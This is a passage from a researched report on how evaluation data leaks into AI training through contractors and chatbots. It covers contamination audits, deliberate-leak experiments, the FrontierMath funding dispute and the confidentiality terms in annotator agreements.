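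A vendor can reduce the risk by giving contractors a chatbot under business terms, but it can't easily stop them from using chatbots on their own phones. Some test owners go further and restrict which channels authors may use to send each other questions. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, has such a restriction.

### Tests that favour the model that helped write them

A language model can also bias a test it writes without leaking anything. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models each write a mathematics test and a language understanding test, then gave every test to all seven. Because some tests were harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score on the same test. They compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written test.

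Suppose a model scores 66% on the test it wrote, where the average is 60%, and 50% on the human-written test, where the average is also 50%. The ratios of its scores to the averages are 1.10 and 1.00, so its "self-bias" is the difference, 0.10. The measured self-bias averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding.

To find the cause, the researchers let models supply one part of a test at a time:

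| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the content of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The separate effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. The row for content is less certain than the others, because the researchers used another model, o3-mini, in place of the people who would have reworded and answered the questions. But the reference answers clearly matter most. If a model writes a wrong answer of 12 in the answer key and gives 12 again when tested, it gets a point, while a better model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong.

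A contractor who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a test question probably does little harm, but one who asks it for the reference answer may give that chatbot a noticeable advantage. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having models reword each other's questions and check their answers against those of other models, and by giving less weight to the more biased tests. The average correlation between their results and those of human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Their tests had definite answers, so the effect of a model-written rubric for a legal memo could be larger or smaller.

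### Judges that favour a relative's students

Model-written training data can create a similar advantage if a related model later grades the test. Li and colleagues tested this with judges that were related to, but not the same as, the model that wrote the training answers. The bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% when each judged a model trained on its own answers. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they were from older series, such as GPT-3.5.

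The bias persisted through an intermediate model. The score was still about 20% when a Mistral model that had learned from one of the judges wrote the training answers for a new copy of Mistral. Drafts from a contractor's chatbot could therefore produce the same bias if the chatbot had learned from the judge's output, even if the two were different models from different companies.

Li and colleagues also mixed model-written answers with human-written ones, which more closely resembles data from a vendor whose contractors only sometimes use chatbots. They varied the model-written share of 30,000 examples from 10% to 70%. The bias grew with the share, with no threshold below which it disappeared. However, the model-written answers in each mixture all came from one model. Contractors use several chatbots and edit the output, so the chatbots' effects might partly cancel out. The bias was smallest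 for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming.

### How to test contractors' submissions directly

None of these studies followed a test question from a chatbot through a worker's draft to a finished submission. Crowdworkers use chatbots, but they choose among the suggestions, edit them and send them to reviewers. Each step could remove or disguise a leaked question.

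A direct test would give workers the same brief and randomly assign them to write alone under supervision, to use a chatbot only for help with wording, or to ask it for ideas. Judges who didn't know which group each submission came from would then compare the submissions with a public benchmark that the chatbot had probably seen, and with new, unpublished questions on the same topics. If chatbot drafts matched the benchmark more often than hand-written ones did, but matched the new questions no more often, the chatbot's memory of the benchmark would be a better explanation than a shared tendency to choose obvious scenarios.

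Testing this is difficult because it takes so many submissions. Suppose 0.1% of hand-written prompts match a benchmark question by chance and chatbot use doubles that rate. A study would need about 23,500 submissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A vendor might have that many in its archive, but few universities could pay for them.

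A much smaller experiment could use planted questions. Researchers could write a few hundred test questions that exist nowhere else, train one copy of an open model on them, and randomly give workers either that copy or the original. If workers with the trained copy submitted even a few distinctive matches to the planted questions, and the other workers submitted none, that would show that leaked questions can survive human editing. The experiment would also show which kinds of request and review let a question through, though not how often commercial chatbots leak real benchmarks.

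Planted questions could also test whether chatbot conversations carry benchmark questions into training data. Researchers could paste a random half of a private set into consumer accounts that allow training, keep the other half offline, and test the provider's later models on both halves. A clearly higher score on the pasted half would be strong evidence that the conversations had been used in training. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that they had not, because a few conversations among billions may affect a model too little to measure.

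## Audits of training data and experiments with deliberate leaks

Researchers who can read a model's training data have found public test questions in many post-training sets, and in one case about half of a test. The effect on scores depends on when the model sees the material and how closely it resembles the test. In the experiments below, the effect ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points. These studies count contamination from any source, and none traces a matching item to the person who added it to the training data.

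### Two ways to find a match

Most developers search for shared sequences of words. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a guide to post-training from the Allen Institute for AI, looked for runs of eight tokens:

1. List every run of eight consecutive tokens in a test prompt.
2. Look for those runs in a training prompt.
3. Mark each token of the test prompt that lies in a shared run.
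4. Count the two prompts as overlapping if more than half of the test prompt's tokens have a mark.

This rule allows for small changes. If a 40-word arithmetic problem reappears with a different number in the middle, the other 39 words are still in sequences that both versions share.

A search for matching runs of eight words can miss a reworded test question. One task in MBPP, a test made up of short Python exercises, reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a program that does this, with notes that describe the input as "A list that may contain other lists" and the result as "A flattened list of all elements". The test prompt is ten words long, so it contains three runs of eight words, and none of them appears in those notes.

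Embedding comparison caught this pair. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists, *a* and *b*, is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The researcher calculates this value for every pair of test and training items, keeps the closest pairs, and has a person or a language model decide which pairs contain the same question.

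That last step is necessary because embeddings also match texts that only share a topic. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), the source of the nested-list example, compared similarity scores with a language model's verdicts on whether pairs were duplicates. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. Above 0.8, 60–85% were, so many of the closest pairs were still false alarms. Lambert and colleagues also tried embeddings but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt of the same general kind, so they went back to matching words.

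### Test questions in public post-training sets

Lambert and colleagues checked public datasets for overlap with the tests they planned to use. They compared only the prompts, because developers often replace the answers with new ones from a model. The table shows the datasets that overlapped with more than 5% of at least one test, grouped by where the prompts came from.

| Source of the prompts | Dataset | Share of each test's items with a match |
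|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | OpenAssistant 2 (English part) | AlpacaEval 18.3% |
| Users' conversations with chatbots | LMSys Chat 1M | Do-Anything-Now 90.3%, JailbreakTrigger 75.0%, AlpacaEval 46.5%, HumanEval 17.7%, MMLU 10.3%, GSM8K 8.9%, and four others |
| Users' conversations with chatbots | WildChat (GPT-4 part) | Do-Anything-Now 54.0%, JailbreakTrigger 9.0% |
| Users' conversations with chatbots | ShareGPT | AlpacaEval 19.2%, TruthfulQA 19.1% |
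| Synthetic or mixed | Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval 70.7% |
| Synthetic or mixed | Daring-Anteater | MATH 30.7% |
| Synthetic or mixed | NuminaMath-TIR | MATH 18.2% |
| Synthetic or mixed | WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now 39.7%, JailbreakTrigger 19.0% |
| Synthetic or mixed | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest 8.2%, HarmBench 6.3% |

No Robots, a set of 9,500 prompts from expert workers, is the only one of these datasets made up of prompts that people wrote specifically for training. It is the closest in the audit to a vendor's product, and it isn't on the list. That is mildly reassuring, but No Robots is about a hundredth the size of LMSys Chat 1M, so it had far fewer chances of a match, and the check would have missed reworded questions. The tests were also public benchmarks, which the workers had no particular reason to know. This kind of audit can't show what happens when the same people write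 both a private test and a training set.

The chat logs are the worst affected, and Lambert and colleagues warn that any dataset of real conversations with models is likely to contain test questions. Some users were presumably trying out benchmark questions. The very high figures for Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger probably have another cause. These tests measure whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make it break its safety rules. People were already using the Do-Anything-Now prompts, so the test and the chat logs may have drawn on the same popular prompts. Similarly, the OpenAssistant figure could mean that a test's creators borrowed from a training set. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the dataset has already seen part of the test.

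Among the synthetic sets, Evol CodeAlpaca matched about 116 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The Tülu team removed the overlap by deleting only 3.5% of the dataset. It also deleted 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR.

The team treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test. It dropped every dataset that overlapped with the tests reserved for the final evaluation. When a dataset overlapped with a test used during development, the team dropped the whole dataset if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise deleted only the matching prompts. Two rounds of this cleaning slightly lowered the model's average score. The decline could mean that the earlier scores were inflated or that the deleted prompts were useful training data.

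### Reworded tests in the Olmo 3 data

Anyone can download the training data of Olmo 3, which is rare for a recent model. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they took 100 of the most similar texts from each of five training datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text duplicated the test item, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the texts it had flagged.

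Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pre-training data and the judge missed some real duplicates. The judge missed 30.4% of one type of CodeForces duplicate and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any type of non-duplicate, measured against the researchers' own hand labels.

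With so many candidates, however, even rare mistakes add up. If the judge compared one MBPP task with 500 unrelated texts and wrongly marked 1% of them as duplicates, the task would appear to have five duplicates when it had none. The second model should have removed most such errors. A more reliable result is that about 40% of the MBPP pairs sampled from the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, far more than the judge's mistakes could explain.

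The definition of a duplicate matters more. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even when the two ask different things. One MBPP task, for example, asks for the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any stretch of a binary string. Its "duplicate" is a common exercise that asks for the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The same method solves both, but a model would still have to notice that it can count each zero as +1 and each one as −1. The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 of their pairs by type:

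| How the training item relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same task in almost the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Same task, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| The opposite task, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general task that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different task with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

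The top three rows are closest to what a worker produces by reusing or rewriting an old prompt. They account for 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Most of the other pairs resemble what a student sees in ordinary study, since programming textbooks also teach algorithms that later appear in exams.

The researchers also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the Olmo team used to report the model's ability. The team filters and publishes its data but still missed these copies. It has since corrected the problem. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries.

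Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed. The best one, a search for shared 50-character strings that OpenAI described for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The filters would probably do better on a vendor's raw delivery, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data, leaving the duplicates that text matching tends to miss. Of nine model releases whose methods the researchers compared, only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for matches in meaning, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

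### Scores after training on duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the model to learn from. For MuSR, each duplicate retold a murder mystery with the same answer and essential reasoning. In the version shown here, the duplicates also changed the facts about the innocent suspect. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

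| Training material | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items that aren't duplicates | – | 68.6 | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on mysteries it had never seen in any form, and training on exact copies of test mysteries helped no more than training on retold ones. It had evidently learned how to solve this type of puzzle rather than memorized the answers. Part of what it learned came from Claude's solutions. In a shorter training run, exact copies with those solutions brought the score to 87.1%, compared with 82.5% for copies with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model.

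The researchers call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the test but not to related tests. For MuSR, the related test was True Detective, another set of mysteries, where the score barely changed. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective before and after (about 28%, compared with 24% for random answers), so that test might have been too hard to show an improvement. The comparison with similar items is also weak for MuSR, because the closest texts in the Olmo data had a similarity of only about 0.4 and weren't MuSR-like problems.

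The results on MBPP were different. Exact copies helped mainly with the copied tasks, as expected from memorization. Duplicates raised the score on the other half by 7.2 points, though this could be due to chance with only about 210 tasks. They also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points. Training on several different solutions to each task seems to have improved the model's programming in general.

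On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised the score from 36.9% to 48.4% on the trained half and 43.4% on the other half. Training on reworded puzzles barely helped, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered both scores to about 28%. These results are hard to interpret because about half the test was already in Olmo 3's training data.

A vendor's delivery would normally contain far fewer duplicates, so the researchers also tried a diluted version. They took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in one half of the test. Four in 10,000 is their estimate of how often a given MBPP task recurs in the Olmo data (40% of the closest 0.1%). After ten passes through the examples, the scores on the other 125 mysteries were:

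| Model | Clean examples only | With duplicates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

The contamination was still heavy. Counting only rewordings of the same task as duplicates lowers the estimated rate for MBPP from four in 10,000 to just over one. Ten passes is also a lot, since the Tülu team settled on two. After five passes, the gain was 12.6 points for Qwen3.5 and 5.2 for Qwen3, but there was none for Olmo 3. Olmo 3's later advantage came partly from a drop in the clean version's score, from 57.4% to 51.0%.

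The scores on the untouched half are the most relevant to a vendor whose experts write both tests and training data. The training data contained no version of those 125 mysteries, only others of the same type, and scores still rose by about ten points. The experiment lacked a third group of models trained on 500 new mysteries by other authors. If those models had gained just as much, practice with the format would explain the result. A smaller gain would suggest that something more specific to MuSR's authors had carried over.

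### Fresh questions for an old test

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, but they can write new questions like those in an existing test and compare the model's scores on both. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Annotators hired by Scale AI wrote all the problems in a matching test, GSM1k, for $20–25 an hour, or about $180,000 in total. Scale initially withheld the problems so that they couldn't leak as GSM8K had.

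If a model does much better on GSM8K than on new problems of equal difficulty, it has probably benefited from training on the old ones or something very like them. This comparison detects contamination by any route, including paraphrases that no filter would find, but it can't show which route was responsible. It also overstates contamination if the new problems are accidentally harder.

Annotator overlap could also keep this method from detecting memorization. If some of the people who wrote GSM1k had also written arithmetic problems for one of Scale's clients, that client's model might do unusually well on GSM1k. The gap between its scores on the two tests would then shrink even if the model had memorized GSM8K.

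### Leaks before and during post-training

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (January 2026), Kocyigit and Yildirim followed a deliberate leak through several stages of training. They continued pre-training four small open models, with between 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics. For one version of each model, they scattered five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items through the first 2 billion tokens, and for the other they left the test items out.

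They then post-trained both versions on clean data, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers. In GRPO, it tries several answers to each question and learns from the ones that score best.

The contaminated models' scores jumped when they were trained on the test items, then fell as training continued. By the end of pre-training, their advantage over the clean models had almost disappeared, so a developer who checked for inflated scores only at that point would have found almost nothing. The advantage returned after post-training on clean data. With one exception, the contaminated models finished more than 2 points ahead of the clean ones, and the smallest model's lead reached 4 points.

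Each of these gaps is uncertain on its own. Kocyigit and Yildirim estimate the standard error of a score as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. For two models that answer about 60% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly, this gives a 95% margin of about 3.7 points on the difference between their scores. The true margin may be smaller, because the calculation treats the scores as independent even though both models answer the same questions. But the calculation also leaves out chance differences between training runs, which could make the margin larger. Nearly all the gaps point the same way, and that is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

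Fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked tests, while GRPO also gave the contaminated models a smaller lead on two tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into real skill. HumanEval is better evidence for this than GSMPlus, because GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, and a model that had seen the originals could score higher without having improved at arithmetic.

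These results apply only partly to leaks through people, because contractors' work usually enters during post-training. In the experiment, the models trained on more than 23 billion tokens of other material after the leak, and the effect faded and later returned. If Ana resells her landlord prompt, it enters the final stages of training with an ideal answer attached, and no comparable amount of other material follows to dilute it. The developer may also train on the set more than once.

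Leaks at that stage can have a much larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item from six tests. The model scored an average of 10.8 points higher on those tests than a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. But the leaked items made up more than a quarter of the training data. A contractor who reuses a dozen prompts with new wording would have a far smaller effect.

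### How many leaked prompts would change a release decision

Suppose Ana's privacy test has 500 prompts, and a model must respond correctly to at least 95% of them, or 475, before its developer can release it. The model succeeds on 93% of prompts it has never seen, so it should get about 465 right and fail the test.

Now suppose that *L* of the prompts have leaked into its training data, and that it always passes those. The expected number of passes is:

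*L* + 0.93 × (500 − *L*) = 465 + 0.07 × *L*

To reach 475, *L* must be at least 10 / 0.07, which rounds up to 143 prompts, or more than a quarter of the test. The number is this high because the model would have passed 93% of the leaked prompts anyway.

A leak of 50 prompts adds only 3.5 passes, or 0.7 points. The standard error of the score is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 500), about 1.1 points, so nobody could detect this leak from the score alone. The leak could still change the decision, because it raises the model's chance of reaching 475 passes from about 4%, through luck alone, to about 13%.

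This calculation assumes that prompts leak at random, but people may be more likely to reuse the difficult ones, such as red-team prompts that worked. In the extreme case, where the model would have failed every leaked prompt, ten leaks would be enough to raise its expected score to the pass mark.

Annotator overlap can have the same effect even if no prompts leak. If the model has learned what Ana and her colleagues reward, and this raises its success rate by two points across the whole test, its expected score is 95%, the same as with 143 randomly leaked prompts. In both cases, the model has roughly a 55% chance of passing. A search of the training data might find the leaked prompts but not the overlap. Testing the model on prompts by new authors would reveal the overlap, because its success rate should fall back to about 93%.

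## Contract terms and separation of staff

A developer or vendor can try to prevent such leaks by forbidding workers to reuse test material, or by assigning test and training work to different people. Published worker agreements contain many rules about reuse, but none of the agreements compared below requires different people for the two kinds of work. Reuse rules are also harder to enforce when someone remembers a good idea than when they keep a file.

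### FrontierMath and its verbal agreement

The best-documented dispute over such terms concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the nonprofit Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems and signed agreements to keep them confidential. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to its paper.

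Epoch AI later explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and OpenAI's competitors had seen none of them.

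Epoch AI and OpenAI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. When Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI disclosed this, some critics demanded a written one. A contributor replied that writing it down wouldn't help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had complied, and companies don't always notice what they train on. A written promise would still have given a whistleblower a document to cite and left OpenAI with more to lose in court.

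An OpenAI researcher answered that the company had not trained on FrontierMath, or on anything derived from or inspired by it. The researcher said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had frozen o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version to announce. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

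Critics also worried that OpenAI could use FrontierMath to guide model development without training on its questions, a use the verbal agreement didn't cover. A developer can run a test on dozens of experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, but the denial didn't extend to later models.

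Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to name the company publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI told only some of them. It called its communication inadequate and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Its current benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to part of the set.

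### Scores on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Epoch AI could compare results on problems with and without OpenAI's access. Problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers range from undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 is harder still. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these scores for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds the solutions back |
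|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have. About three would be expected if access made no difference and the two groups of problems were equally hard. So there is no sign that OpenAI's access raised its scores.

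These comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect, though. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 15 points. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, so it could have worked out the answers itself or paid mathematicians to do so. For Tier 4, Epoch AI holds back both the problems and the solutions, but that comparison has even fewer problems.

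In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. The corrections provide another way to check for leaked solutions. If OpenAI's models had repeatedly given wrong answers from the old answer key, and other companies' models had not, that would suggest OpenAI's models had trained on the key.

That month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the new version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. Anthropic had no agreement giving it the problems, so a model could evidently do well without the access OpenAI had. A leak could have added at most 13 points to Fable 5's score on either set, but a leak could still make a weaker model look much better than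 it is.

### Secrecy rules for Tier 4

For Tier 4, Epoch AI added a rule that the mathematicians communicate only through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes the nondisclosure agreement that contained this rule. It was meant to prevent a language model from scanning ordinary email and accidentally training on the problems.

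The problem writers still had to show their work to OpenAI's o4-mini, because a problem earned its writer $7,500 only if the model failed to solve it. In May 2025, thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley testing candidate problems on it. Many of those problems therefore reached OpenAI's servers before they became part of the test. Under the terms described earlier, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its API or business accounts by default, so the type of account mattered more for keeping the problems out of training data than the choice of messaging app.

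Testing the questions on o4-mini also affected what the test measured. Problems that o4-mini could solve earned nothing, so the set would tend to make it look worse than an equally capable model with different weaknesses. Vendors create the same bias when they pay only for prompts that a client's model fails.

### What workers agree to

Annotators usually accept a standard agreement by clicking a button, and few negotiate the terms. HumanSignal's *Contractor Terms of Use* cover people who do annotation work for the company's customers. Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* (2025) covers people who work directly for the Canadian AI company. Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, from the developer Reka AI, has almost the same wording on confidentiality and ownership as Moonvalley's. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* apply to all of Scale AI's platforms for workers.

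| | HumanSignal | Moonvalley | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | No stated end date | Until five years after the agreement ends | No stated end date |
| Ownership | The company owns all work, including ideas | The company owns all work, including ideas | – |
| Copies | The worker deletes any copies at the end | The worker returns all material at the end | No copies on personal devices or in personal email |
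| Work for others | Allowed | No similar work for competitors during the agreement or for 12 months afterwards | – |
| Language models | No use without permission in the task instructions; no pasting of task content without written consent | No "automated tools or scripts" | No bots, scripts or outside tools unless an administrator requires them |
| Checks | The company may verify the work | Access to business records; keystroke and screen recording | – |
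| Penalties | Loss of pay, suspension, court orders | Termination, loss of pay, court orders | Removal from tasks, disabled accounts |

A dash means that the guidelines don't address the point. Outlier's workers also accept separate terms of use.

HumanSignal is the only one of the three to name language models, and it bans both of the uses that can cause a leak. One ban covers completing tasks with a model, which is how Bruno might submit a benchmark question that his chatbot had memorized. The other covers pasting task content into a model, as Ana might do when she asks a chatbot to improve her wording, exposing a private test. The bans are unlikely to stop everyone, since a direct request reduced model use but didn't eliminate it in the Prolific experiment described earlier.

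Moonvalley has the strongest powers to investigate. It can record keystrokes and screens, and can ask for a worker's business records until a year after the last project. A recording could show Ana pasting a prompt from an old file, but if she retypes the scenario from memory, it will look like ordinary writing. Records of what she wrote for other companies would be more useful, but she has probably promised those companies to keep them confidential.

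The penalties are small compared with the possible damage. HumanSignal can refuse to pay for the affected tasks, but that might save it only a few hundred dollars when the contractor has ruined a test that took months to write. Losing the account is more serious for a contractor who depends on it. But contractors will weigh any penalty against the chance of getting caught, which is low if nobody compares one client's test with another client's training data.

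### Files and remembered ideas

A ban on copies is simple to apply to the file in which Ana keeps her approved prompts, but she can't delete what she remembers. Outlier's guidelines forbid her to save project material on her own devices, print it, email it to herself or keep records of it elsewhere. HumanSignal requires her to delete copies and "derivations" when the agreement ends.

The ownership clauses also cover ideas. HumanSignal owns any ideas a worker conceives in connection with a task and treats them as confidential. Moonvalley's definition of what it owns also includes ideas and concepts. If Ana invented the landlord scenario on a HumanSignal project and later rewrote it for a rival vendor, with a lodger and entirely new wording, she would probably break the agreement even though no text filter would find a match.

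Moonvalley's terms go further on rubrics and instructions. Workers may not use "any knowledge gained through the platform" to develop similar guidelines for someone else or to advise others on good data labeling. This would bar Ana from rebuilding a test's grading rules from memory for another client, the guideline contamination described at the start. Taken literally, it would also bar her from telling a colleague that short instructions work better than long ones, which makes the clause hard to obey and probably hard to enforce.

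Ana's memory also makes a violation hard to prove. Moonvalley exempts information that a worker developed independently, without using or referring to the company's material. If Ana has forgotten where a scenario came from, she may believe she invented it. The company could show that the two prompts are similar, but two people can independently think of a story about a landlord who spies on tenants.

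If Ana reuses a training prompt in a test, a different difficulty arises, because she knew the prompt before the test's owner hired her. Moonvalley exempts earlier knowledge as long as she "rightfully" knew it. Apple's agreement for people on work assignments exempts it only if the worker had no duty to keep it confidential. A prompt she had written under another vendor's confidentiality terms wouldn't qualify for Apple's exemption, so Apple has a stronger claim to secrecy than Moonvalley. Neither rule helps the test's owner find out that the prompt is already in someone's training data.

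A worker's promise to the second buyer may be more useful. HumanSignal requires workers to guarantee that they are the sole owners of everything they submit. Suppose Ana writes a test prompt for one vendor, which then owns it, and later submits the same prompt through HumanSignal as training material. She has also broken her promise to HumanSignal, which could act on the breach without knowing about the test. It is less clear whether submitting a reworded prompt would break the promise, since copyright generally protects wording, not ideas.

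### Reuse between projects at the same vendor

The agreements are weakest when the same vendor supplies both the test and the training data, which may also be when the risk is greatest. HumanSignal forbids workers to reuse task content for any purpose "other than performing Tasks for the Company". If Ana's training project also comes through HumanSignal, she could reasonably conclude that reuse is allowed, because that project is also a task for the company. HumanSignal could reply that its confidentiality clause permits only the use that a task makes necessary, but the terms don't specifically forbid using an idea from one customer's project in another's.

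Outlier's guidelines leave a similar gap. They forbid workers to take material out of Scale's systems, including by sharing information across Scale's platforms. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* (2023), an earlier version, lacked the part about platforms. The addition would bar a worker from moving a prompt from Remotasks to Outlier, but it does not clearly cover moving one between two clients' projects on Outlier. Scale might argue that submitting an old prompt shares confidential content with the new client. An explicit ban on reuse between projects would remove the ambiguity.

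These rules also bind only the worker. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* lets the platform share a worker's content with other workers so that they can complete tasks. A project manager who put Ana's landlord prompt into the instructions for forty other writers might therefore not be breaking any promise to her. The test's owner would have to rely on its own contract with the vendor.

Moonvalley's agreement with its annotators lets the company train models on any work they do, with no exception for evaluation items. Annotators who write a test therefore cannot ensure that it will be used only for testing. They are in much the same position as the FrontierMath contributors, who had to keep the problems secret but had no control over what the owner did with them.

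### Developers' terms for their suppliers

Developers can impose stricter duties on vendors. Under OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), suppliers must run an information security program, put qualified senior staff in charge of it, and review it at least once a year. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) extend safeguards to all subcontractor systems, staff and processes that handle confidential data.

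OpenAI's *Supplier DPA*, a data processing agreement, defines a breach to include any unauthorized processing of OpenAI's data. It also overrides conflicting terms in the main contract. If test prompts count as OpenAI's data, a vendor that adapted one for another client would commit a breach even if no hacker were involved. The definition is much harder to apply when a contractor reproduces the idea of a prompt from memory, without opening any file.

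The developer also has no direct control over the people who do the work. Appen (2022), another labeling vendor, says in its customer terms that the contributors who may perform its services are independent contractors, not employees. The developer's rules reach them only if the vendor includes those rules in its own agreements and enforces them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains voluntary commitments by model developers, and AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also voluntary. Neither places a duty on a freelance annotator unless a company writes one into a contract.

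Supplier terms also protect only the developer, so the public needs other safeguards against a developer that trains on test questions itself. OpenAI could have trained on FrontierMath even with perfect security at every vendor. Only a promise by OpenAI, or Epoch AI's decision to hold some problems back, could address that risk.

### Different people for tests and training

Separating people avoids having to prove what anyone remembered. AI researchers used several forms of separation between 2022 and 2024, and each one kept a different group of people apart:

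- For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI divided customers' prompts by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.
- For LIMA (2023), a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, the researchers divided themselves into two groups. One wrote prompts for training and the other wrote prompts for the test.
- For Llama 3 (2024), Meta denied its modelling teams access to the prompts for human evaluation.

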